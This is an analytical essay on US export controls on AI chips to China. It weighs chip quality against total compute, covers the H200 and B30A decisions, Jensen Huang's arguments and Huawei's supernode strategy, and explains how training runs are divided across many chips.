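A chip's rank doesn't show how far behind it is. At 8 bits, the H20 has about 6% of a B300's arithmetic speed and the H200 has about 40%, yet officials defended both as safely below the best. Lutnick's two standards also lead to different limits. A limit tied to the fourth-best American chip rises whenever American designers improve their products, while a limit set one step above China's chips rises only when Chinese designers improve theirs.

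By the second standard, the H200 was a generous choice. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that it has 32% more processing power than the Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. They expect the gap to grow because Huawei itself forecasts slower improvement than Nvidia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, had already objected to a standard of "selling China our fourth best chip". In his letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he asked for a limit only slightly above what China can produce in commercial quantities, and for a cap on total compute.

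Chips a generation behind were still in use at the frontier when Trump approved the H200, a Hopper chip, for export in December 2025. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips at the time, including all of the top seven. ChinaTalk's own example also uses Hopper chips for large-scale training. So even if access to the best chips decides what a country can do, exporting the previous generation isn't necessarily harmless.

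Ranking single chips can also mislead because a buyer can make up for a weaker chip's performance by buying more of them if the price is low enough. One example is the B30A, a Blackwell chip that the government was reportedly considering for export in October 2025. It would reportedly have half the performance of a B300 at half the price, so a buyer could get the same total performance for the same money by buying twice as many. Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) therefore concluded that the two chips would offer roughly equivalent capabilities.

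The officials also relied on quantity, telling Albergotti that too few H200s would go to China to matter. But by 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, as Huamani and Rugaber report from a congressional committee's figures. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approved chips are equivalent to at least 0.88 million H100s, as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. Tencent and its subsidiaries alone received approval for 150,000 chips, enough for a training cluster on the scale that ChinaTalk describes.

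Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of those chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. Nobody has yet seen what Chinese developers would do with large numbers of H200s.

The argument that chip sales will keep China dependent is separate, and it would need support even if everyone agreed about chip quality. Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips keeps China from developing its own, as Caputo and Curi report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (2026). But Chinese companies cannot become dependent on chips that their government discourages them from buying. "They're rejecting our chips," Sacks said within days of the H200 announcement, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's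 *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had similarly objected that the H20 decision clashed with China's drive for self-reliance. Administration officials instead took the resistance as evidence that Chinese leaders also believed imports would weaken the incentive to build a domestic alternative.

### Where total compute still matters

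Even ChinaTalk limits its claim to which country will have the most powerful model. It concedes that "aggregate compute matters, especially for the broad diffusion of AI across an economy". Offices, factories and hospitals that use AI create millions of small, separate computing tasks, which a country can spread over many chips without linking all the chips together. The essay also leaves cost out of its argument, although it notes that Huaweiopolis would pay much more for its compute.

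Some American AI executives worried more about this kind of use than about training. They told Albergotti that Chinese companies could put H200s in data centres around the world and sell AI services more cheaply than American firms. To compete this way, a company needs enough chips to serve its customers and a model good enough to sell, though not necessarily the most powerful one.

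## The case that total compute decides

On this view, a country's AI capacity depends on the combined performance of all its chips, so enough good chips can do most of what the best ones can. Supporters accept that quality matters, since a weak chip adds little to the total, but they deny that an older chip is safe to export just because a newer one exists.

Analysts who emphasize total compute differ on how much chip quality matters. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote that which chips China can buy "matters far less than how many". Four months later, Phillips-Robins and Tan gave quantity and quality equal weight. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls total computing power the best single measure of what a country's AI hardware industry produces, but adds that a country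 needs both strong chips and very large numbers of them.

### What a larger total allows

An AI company divides its compute between research, training the models it releases, and running them for users. Training the released models takes a small share. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final training probably accounts for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

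A country short of compute can therefore still build a leading model if it gives that model priority. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the policy institute, compares such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one excellent product but cannot supply a large market or cheaply try out new products. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and did not think this would show that export controls had failed. A compute shortage would limit how many companies could compete at the frontier, how many models they could train at once and how widely they could deploy them.

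This makes the argument harder to test, because a strong Chinese model is no longer evidence against it. It also shows that the two camps partly disagree about what matters. ChinaTalk's essay is about which country will have the most powerful model, while Heim focuses on which country can use AI most widely.

A shortage of compute can also lead to further shortages, as Heim explained in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. A company with too few chips might serve 1 million users instead of 10 million. It then collects less data and revenue, so it has less to spend on chips for its next model. This argument assumes that more people want the service than the company can serve. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, pointed out in the same interview that AI chips reportedly cost less to rent in China than in the United States, which suggested that either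 chips were not scarce or demand was weak.

Followers can also save on experiments by copying what worked for the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* acknowledges that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, but developers can partly compensate by using their compute more efficiently. If copying saved a lot, followers would spend a larger share of their research compute on final training. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

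Heim's boldest claim is that if each AI agent does the work of an employee, a country with ten times as much compute as another can run ten times as many agents. But this holds only if the two countries' chips are similar. Nvidia's newest chips can run far more agents than their arithmetic speed suggests, so a country could lead in H100-equivalents and still run fewer agents.

Older chips can run ordinary chatbots for large numbers of users. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that with 100,000 H200s, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported.

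### Why older chips still count

American companies were still using Nvidia's older chips in 2025, alongside its newer ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists the chips in Colossus, the data-centre fleet of Elon Musk's company xAI, in June 2025: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s. The H100s and H200s supplied more than 70% of its computing power. ITIF, another Washington think tank, nevertheless argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that selling the H200 would not squander America's main advantage, because Nvidia had already moved on to better chips.

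Leading developers still wanted such capacity a year later. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 2025 fleet's total, so Anthropic was probably renting mostly H100s and H200s.

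An H200 does 8-bit arithmetic at about 40% of a B300's speed, so five H200s can do as much of it as two B300s. The extra chips raise the cost, and IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and four big technology companies shared them equally, each would have 750,000, with nearly three times the capacity of Colossus, the largest data centre at the time. The sale would also give China more compute in 2026 than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. The comparison with Colossus soon became less striking, because by May 2026 xAI was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice one company's share.

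A small sale would matter much less. Phillips-Robins expected that if China received only a few hundred thousand H200s, many would replace chips its companies would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad. Actual sales were probably smaller still. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). IFP gives the 2025 price of an H200 as $40,000 to $55,000, so $2.4 billion would buy roughly 44,000 to 60,000 chips, or more if Nvidia charged less.

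### The B30A: half a chip at half the price

The B30A, the cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia wanted to sell in China, is the clearest example of trading quality for quantity. It would reportedly have one logic die and four stacks of memory, half as many of each as the B300. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates what it would cost to match a B300 cluster with twice as many B30As.

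Servers make up 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, the network between them 19% and energy 10%. With B30As, the servers would cost 1.1 times as much and the network twice as much, because it would have to connect twice as many chips. Energy would cost 0.8 times as much. The total is

**0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24**

so the same peak performance would cost about a quarter more, a difference that IFP thinks Chinese subsidies could easily cover.

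The estimate assumes that both clusters achieve the same utilisation. This is reasonable for the B30A, which would share the B300's design, software and ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. The assumption would be much riskier for Huawei's chips.

IFP then estimated how much new compute each country would acquire in 2026. It assumed that American designers would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese designers the equivalent of 167,000. It also assumed that American buyers would get three quarters of the chips that did not go to China, and that buyers in partner countries would get the rest.

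The scenarios differ in how much China buys and in whether factories can make extra chips to meet its demand. Suppose Nvidia planned to make eight chips, six for the United States and two for its partners, and China then ordered four. If factories could make four more, the United States and its partners would still get all eight. Otherwise, they would get only four, three of them for the United States.

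| Scenario for 2026 | What China gets from American designers | US lead if factories make extra chips | US lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | nothing | 31× | 31× |
| Exports banned, some smuggling | 4% of all planned chips | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| Conservative exports | 26% of Nvidia's planned chips | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| Baseline exports | 45% of Nvidia's planned chips | 2.4× | 1.7× |
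| Aggressive exports | 45% of all planned chips | 1.6× | China leads, 1.1× |

The 26% figure is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% figure is based on 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling chipmaking equipment and accounted for well over 40% of some equipment makers' revenue. For the scenario with aggressive exports and extra production, IFP writes that China gets 31% of planned chips, but the 1.6-fold lead follows only if China gets the equivalent of 45% of planned chips, which would be 31% of the enlarged output.

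Smuggling 4% of American designers' output to China would cut the US lead from 31 times to less than 12. The smuggled chips, equivalent to 276,000 B300s, would exceed China's entire domestic production.

These ratios cover only chips acquired in 2026, so they exaggerate how quickly the overall balance would shift. Suppose the United States began the year with the equivalent of 4 million B300s and China with 400,000, a ten-to-one lead. Conservative exports with extra production would leave the United States with 5.4 times China's total stock, but only 4.0 times China's new chips. Phillips-Robins overlooks this difference and presents a similar IFP range for the H200 as a forecast of installed compute.

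IFP estimated that unlimited H200 exports would leave the United States with 1.3 to 4.0 times as much new compute as China if Blackwell chips worked at 8 bits. If American companies could make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, the lead would be 2.1 to 6.7 times. IFP expected a lead of 21 to 49 times under a complete ban, so exporting even this older chip would remove most of the lead.

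The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to allow exports of the B30A, so nobody can check the scenarios against actual sales. The larger scenarios also depend on China letting its companies buy freely. IFP expected China's import limits to be short-lived or to narrow, but China continued to restrict imports after Trump approved the H200.

### Uncertain totals and divided ownership

A policy based on total compute needs an estimate of that total, and estimates vary widely. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the US government expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and they cite a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 800,000. McGuire, citing the same firm, writes that a memory shortage limited Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, though it had enough logic dies for many more.

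Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If those chips provide as much compute per watt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, they amount to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

Such errors can change a conclusion considerably. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, calculated that a million H200s would increase the compute China installed in 2026 by 250% compared with relying on its own chips. This implies domestic production equivalent to about 400,000 H200s. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is more than twice as high, which would make the increase at most about 115%.

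Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that officials can combine intelligence with industry data and then decide which mistake would be worse, selling China too much or costing American companies sales. Uncertainty about Chinese factories would also matter less if exports were large. If China's own production were double what IFP assumed, the US lead under a complete ban would fall from 31 times to about 15. Under conservative exports, the extra production would reduce the lead only from 4.0 times to 3.5.

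Critics, including ChinaTalk, also object that no single Chinese company controls the national total. But American compute is divided too. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the five American developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply. Companies can also rent capacity to each other, as xAI did to its competitor Anthropic. And a company may not need most of a country's chips. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would have matched Colossus 2 as it stood in March 2026. Divided ownership makes it harder to build one exceptionally large model but does less to stop several companies from building good ones.

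### When the total hides weak chips

The total can also overstate the performance of weak chips. Supporters of this view weight each chip by its performance, which answers the objection to simple chip counts, but they usually rely on published peak performance. McGuire uses total processing performance and acknowledges that it omits how well chips perform in practice. By that measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C has 80% of the H100's performance, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered only about 60%. A total based on published figures would therefore overstate the compute of a stock of 910Cs by about a third relative to H100s.

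Lower-precision arithmetic can widen the gap further. Heim estimated that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 B200s, which is about right for 16-bit arithmetic. For 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C runs no faster than 16-bit, China would need about 560,000, even if linking so many chips caused no loss of performance.

The argument from total compute is more convincing for Nvidia's older or cut-down chips than for Huawei's. A buyer of H200s or B30As gets mature software and chips that American developers already know how to use in large clusters. A country that relies on Huawei's 910Cs needs many more chips than the published totals suggest.

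## The case that numbers, electricity and software make up for weaker chips

On this view, neither chip quality nor chip quantity will hold China back for long. Chinese factories can make more chips, the country has the electricity to run them, and engineers can link them into large systems and write software that gets more work out of each chip. American controls therefore cost American companies sales without doing much to slow Chinese AI. The best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned as chief executive, according to the company. Huawei describes its own products in similar terms, though it is more open about how far its chips trail.

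### Huang's argument

Huang gave his reasoning in April 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Jensen Huang*. Patel had asked about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find serious security flaws in widely used software. He cited estimates that China had a tenth of American compute, and suggested that this gap gave American companies time to fix their software before a Chinese developer built a similar model.

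Huang replied that the controls could work that way only if China had no compute at all. He said, without giving figures, that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China has such capacity in abundance.

Huang argued that China can make up for weaker chips with numbers because AI work runs in parallel, so many chips can share it. Chinese factories are limited to roughly the 7-nanometre generation of chips because the United States blocks sales of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print finer circuits. Huang called such chips "essentially Hopper" and said developers had trained most current models on Hopper chips. By his reasoning, China could use several times as many. They would need more electricity, but he said China has plenty, along with data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered". Nvidia has to keep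 increasing the work its chips do per watt because American customers are short of power. He argued that a country with free power can ignore that measure and use old chips.

The comparison with Hopper is only partly right. Huawei's 910C is close to the H100 in speed at 16 bits, but the newer Ascend 950 is only half as fast as the H100 at 8 bits. Huang's multiples are also too small to match American output. Ten times Huawei's expected production for 2026 would be 15 million chips, equivalent to 8.8 million H100s, or 38% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce.

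Cheap electricity doesn't pay for many extra chips, because energy is only about a tenth of the cost of a B300 cluster, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. Abundant power helps more where grid connections are the main obstacle, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks this is true of the United States. He says energy shortages take longer to fix than chip shortages, which last two or three years at most. "Once you can build one, you can build ten," he said of chipmaking equipment. But he was talking about Nvidia's suppliers, who can buy EUV machines.

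Patel also objected that Chinese chips have slower memory, perhaps by almost a factor of ten. The memory in Nvidia's Rubin is about seven times as fast as the 910C's. Huang answered that "Huawei is a networking company" and could link its chips together, as Nvidia does with the 72 chips in its rack. He added that China has plenty of HBM2, an older generation of memory.

ChinaTalk replied that no network can send data to a chip as fast as the chip's own memory can. Eight B200s together read 64 terabytes per second from memory but exchange only 14.4 over the links between them. That is true, but under Huang's proposal the network carries only intermediate results. If a company splits a model across seven slow chips, each chip reads its seventh of the weights from its own memory, and together they read as fast as one chip with seven times the bandwidth.

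Memory is the harder problem, because every added chip needs its own. Epoch AI identifies the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026, so Huang's remedy of adding chips would use more of the component that China is shortest of.

### Huawei's strategy

Huawei's executives say their chips are weaker than American ones. Ren Zhengfei, the company's chief executive, told Chinese state media in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were one generation behind and that the company was using cluster computing to improve performance, according to TechCentral's *Huawei bets on brains over brawn in AI chip race* (2025). Three months later Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". Huawei would therefore use the processes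 it could get and connect more chips.

Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, describes this as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power. In August 2025, Huawei's data-centre base in Guizhou, in south-western China, held more than 238,000 Ascend cards with a combined speed of 75,800 petaFLOP/s, or about 0.32 petaFLOP/s per card. If Huawei was counting 16-bit arithmetic, each card had about a third of an H100's speed, and all the cards together were equivalent to about 77,000 H100s.

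The strategy's main product is Huawei's SuperPoD, or supernode, a scale-up domain much larger than Nvidia's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that one Ascend chip has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*. Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs has 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, so by that estimate it has about 1.8 times the computing power.

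The next system, the Atlas 950, joins up to 8,192 chips. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin rack. Huawei would use 114 times as many chips, so each Nvidia chip would do as much arithmetic as 17 of Huawei's.

Xu also announced a cluster of 64 such systems for the end of 2026, with more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs, and called it "unequivocally" the world's most powerful. The date is doubtful because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in all of 2026, fewer than one full-size cluster needs. At the speed Xu gave, the cluster would equal about 265,000 H100s, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Colossus 1 alone.

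By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its smaller 910C supernodes, up from just over 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, they would contain about 384,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. Huawei also said that its next chip, the Ascend 960, was ahead of schedule, with the first version due in early 2027. The supernode it presented for that chip matches the total speed of the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 with only 4,096 chips. Huawei therefore still depends on making each chip stronger as well as connecting more of them.

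Huawei argues that large systems use their chips more fully. Wang Tao, another rotating chairman, said communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of conventional servers (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). In Huawei's simulations, building a 100,000-chip cluster from supernodes of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers raised utilisation 2.75-fold. A comparison with Nvidia's current 72-chip racks would be a harder test, and results from real training runs would be better evidence.

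### Software and fixed thresholds

Better software could also weaken export rules that set a fixed limit on hardware. Gupta, Walker and Reddie made this argument early, in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024). They noted that the Chinese company Tencent used Nvidia's H20, then legal to export, for its Hunyuan-Large model. They argued that more efficient methods had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

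Suppose developers halve the arithmetic needed for a given result every year. After three years, a chip just below the export limit can do eight times as much useful work, although neither the chip nor the rule has changed. A rule meant to keep a particular capability out of reach therefore gets weaker every year. The effect on a rule meant to preserve an American lead is less clear, because American developers can use the same methods on better chips. Huang says half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that a shortage of compute pushes them to invent better algorithms. Those algorithms would close the gap only if American developers could not copy them, or if they helped weak chips more than strong ones.

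Huang's main evidence for software's power comes from Nvidia's own chips. He told Patel that Blackwell is 50 times as energy-efficient as Hopper, although its transistors are only about 75% better. Other improvements would have to supply the remaining factor of nearly 30, but these include larger packages, shorter number formats and the 72-chip network, which are all hardware. The 50-fold gain is also in energy efficiency, which Huang says a country with abundant power can ignore. And Nvidia designed these improvements for its own products, so they have increased its lead over Huawei.

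Software can still recover performance that a weaker system wastes. Huawei Cloud reported that moving from separate cards to its 384-chip system, with new serving software, raised output from 600 to 2,400 tokens per second per card, according to Geopolitechs. The fourfold gain came from software and networking together, so it doesn't show what software could do alone. Xu praised the Chinese developer DeepSeek for training models with much less compute, but said that computing power would remain key to AI, "especially" in China.

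### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang warned during the Biden administration that China would respond to the controls by developing its own advanced chips, according to Fortune (2026). By April 2026 he said this had happened. He told Patel that the controls had "accelerated their chip industry" and forced Chinese AI developers to concentrate on domestic designs. He cited Huawei's record year, the stock-market listings of several Chinese chip companies and Nvidia's lost market share.

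Better software is the most plausible way to make up for weaker chips. Nvidia's programming tools improved partly because leading AI companies used them in demanding ways and exposed faults for Nvidia to fix. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, since they have few alternatives and often publish how their models work. Some of this is already visible. The number of customers using Ascend chips through Huawei's cloud rose from 321 to 1,714 in the year to August 2025. After DeepSeek released its models openly, customers sent Huawei complaints and suggestions, and Huawei responded by promising to open-source most of its CANN software by the end of 2025.

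Epoch AI nevertheless calls the process "nascent". DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

Huawei's history also makes it hard to say how much the chip controls changed. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019, before the United States restricted AI chip sales in 2022. It began work on UnifiedBus, the technology that links chips in its supernodes, in 2019, the year the United States put it on the Entity List. Xu says Huawei chose to concentrate on connecting chips because it lacked access to advanced manufacturing. This supports the idea that American restrictions redirected Huawei's engineering. But the restrictions that started this work were on Huawei itself, and lifting the limits on Nvidia's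 sales would not remove them.

Critics also reply that extra demand cannot speed up production much when Chinese manufacturers already sell all they can make. If memory limits Huawei's output, Huawei cannot make more chips in the short run to replace banned Nvidia chips, so a ban leaves Chinese buyers with fewer chips in total. Patel asked why Huang assumed that Huawei would replace every chip Nvidia didn't sell. Huang answered that Chinese buyers "use twice as many" of the weaker chips, which assumes that the extra chips exist.

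The shortage weakens Huang's argument but doesn't refute it. Customers who cannot buy Nvidia chips may pay more for Huawei's, which would help finance new factories, and their engineers have more reason to improve Huawei's software. Both effects take years, while the loss of imported compute is immediate. How much these effects matter depends on whether the next few years are more important than the following decade, which Patel and Huang disagreed about.

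### Selling chips to keep developers on American software

Huang concludes that the United States should sell chips to China while keeping its lead. He told Patel that American companies should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy, and that nobody was proposing to "ship everything to China". Under that policy, Chinese developers would continue writing software for Nvidia's platform. Many of them release their models openly, so companies in India, Africa or the Middle East that adopted those models would get the best performance from American hardware. If Chinese developers designed their models for Huawei's chips instead, Huawei would gain that advantage. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

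Huang's reasoning differs from that of officials who would sell older chips because they consider them too weak to matter. He accepts that his chips would give China more compute, but he thinks keeping the market is worth it and that China would reach dangerous capabilities anyway.

Patel questioned whether sales create lasting dependence, since Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years and Chinese electric cars and phones still came to dominate there. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, and cited the persistence of the x86 and ARM processor designs. But the largest AI developers do switch. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang conceded that this was possible but said it took a lot of work. Dependence is therefore probably stronger among small companies that use software without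 modifying it than among the leading Chinese developers.

The Chinese government's resistance to imports is a more immediate problem for the policy. In January 2026, Fortune ran the headline that China had reportedly told technology firms to pause H200 orders. If Chinese officials want to reserve the market for domestic suppliers, American permission to export cannot secure Nvidia's share. They may instead let in just enough foreign chips to cover the shortage while Huawei expands. China would then get the compute, and Nvidia would still lose the market.

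Nvidia and Huawei both have money at stake. Huang told investors in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year, and told Yahoo Finance that the market was growing by about 50% a year. Huawei says it intends to make its AI income from hardware, so it gains if customers believe that many weak chips are as good as a few strong ones. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book". Supporters of the controls can also have commercial interests. Anthropic, whose chief executive favours the controls, competes with Chinese developers. Huang complained that the policy sacrificed the chip industry to benefit "one company".

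Several of the factual claims can be checked regardless of who gains from them. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang said "millions". Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. Training runs and measured performance can also show whether large groups of Ascends can train a leading model and how quickly Huawei's software improves.

Huang's forecast that Chinese technology will become the standard in other countries will take longer to test. As Patel pointed out, Huawei's chips would have to compete abroad with Nvidia chips made on far more advanced processes, and cheap Chinese electricity would not help a data centre in India. Huawei would also need spare chips to export, and it is unlikely to have them while it cannot meet demand at home.

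## Whether many weaker chips can train a frontier model

Training is the hardest test of Huang's proposal to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because thousands of chips have to work together on one model. Theory suggests that many weak chips can do this efficiently if the network between them is fast enough. Huawei has trained a large model on its own chips, but on a much smaller cluster than frontier developers use. Using Huawei's chips in place of Nvidia's best would also cost several times as much.

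### How engineers divide a training run

An AI model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. In one training step, the model processes a batch of text, often several million tokens, and predicts each next token. The chips then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, which show how each weight should change to improve the predictions. Once the chips have applied these corrections, the next step begins.

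Engineers can divide this work among chips in four basic ways, and they combine several for large models. One, expert parallelism, applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What they exchange | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a copy of the model and part of the batch | gradients for every weight | once per step |
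| Tensor parallelism | part of each layer's weight tables | partial results, which the chips add together | in every layer, forwards and backwards |
| Pipeline parallelism | a few of the layers | activations, and later their gradients | wherever one chip's layers end and another's begin |
| Expert parallelism | some of the experts | activations of the tokens that use each expert | in every layer with experts |

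Tensor parallelism is usually the most demanding, because the chips cannot start the next multiplication until they have added up their partial results. Engineers try to keep it within a small group of chips joined by the fastest links. Data parallelism moves a great deal of data, but only at the end of each step. Each copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per weight, according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). For a model with 700 billion weights, that is about 1.4 trillion numbers per copy at every step, divided among the chips that hold the copy.

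Pipeline parallelism needs little traffic but makes chips wait. The chips with the last layers have nothing to do until the first activations reach them, and the chips with the first layers later wait for gradients to come back. To shorten the wait, engineers cut the batch into pieces and send them through one after another, as on an assembly line. The share of time that chips spend idle is then

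**(stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)**

With 16 stages and 64 pieces, chips are idle for 15/79 of the time, or 19%. Engineers can reduce the idle time by giving each chip two separate blocks of layers, so that every piece passes through the pipeline twice. The 64 pieces then count as 128, and the idle share falls to 10.5%. A newer schedule removes the waiting almost completely but needs about twice as much memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the extra memory a minor drawback in a large cluster, where memory is plentiful.

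### Why weaker chips exchange more

Splitting the same work among more chips increases the total amount of data the chips have to move. Each multiplication is like a box whose three dimensions are the two sides of the weight table and the number of tokens. The box's volume represents the arithmetic, and its surface area represents the data moved.

Suppose a company replaces every chip in a large cluster with eight chips, each an eighth as fast. If engineers can halve each chip's box in all three dimensions, every new chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data. The total traffic doubles, although the total arithmetic stays the same.

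That is the best case. If the company used the extra chips only to hold more copies of the model, every copy would have to exchange gradients for every weight, so total gradient traffic would rise eightfold. Each weak chip therefore needs between a quarter and all of the old chip's link speed, though it does only an eighth of the work.

A cluster is limited by how fast its links are relative to its arithmetic, and a weak chip can do well by that standard. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated training on several generations of Nvidia hardware and found that H100s began to lose utilisation on slightly smaller training runs than A100s did. An H100 server does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as an A100 server, but its link to other servers is only twice as fast.

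### Where adding chips stops paying

The same simulations give a rough limit on the size of a training run. For a three-month run on H100s joined by ordinary data-centre links, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once the run reached about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the size of the largest training run at the time of the study.

No cluster of Huawei chips is likely to come near this theoretical limit soon, because Huawei makes too few chips. Doing 2×10²⁸ operations in three months would take about 2.6 million H100s running at their full 16-bit speed, and more in practice. That is about three times the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

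Beyond the limit, extra chips would still help for a while. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation would typically fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the cluster would give about 60 to 70% more useful computation.

The next obstacle is latency, the time a message or calculation takes to start, however little data it involves. A model must process its layers in order, and each training step must wait for the one before. The study assumed a delay of 9 millionths of a second for each multiplication and found that no number of chips could complete a run larger than about 2×10³¹ FLOP in three months. This limit doesn't depend on chip speed, so stronger chips would not remove it.

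These thresholds are very uncertain because they depend on how large a batch developers can use. A larger batch lets chips do more work in parallel, but beyond a certain size it hardly improves the gradients. In their main case, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the largest useful batch grows with the sixth root of training compute. Measurements by DeepSeek suggested that it grows with about the cube root, which would raise the threshold for falling utilisation from 2×10²⁸ to 3×10³³ FLOP.

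A faster network also raises the threshold. When the simulation linked all the H100s at the speed Nvidia uses inside a single server, utilisation stayed high up to about 4×10²⁹ FLOP, 20 times the original limit. This is the best theoretical support for Huawei's strategy of joining far more chips on its fastest network than Nvidia does.

The model leaves out breakdowns, which are a serious problem for a cluster of weak chips. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 55 failures a day, and one of 675,000 about 370. Because the chips normally wait for one another, a single failure can stop the whole run until engineers or software replace the faulty chip and reload a saved copy of the AI model. Huawei (2026) acknowledges that larger conventional clusters often have lower utilisation and frequent interruptions, and presents its own systems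 as the solution.

### Huawei's large systems and Nvidia's rack

In a conventional AI cluster, fast links connect the eight chips in each server, but links between servers are much slower. Many developers therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism within one server. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei designed to remove this limit. Most of the team work at Huawei, so the paper's figures are the manufacturer's own.

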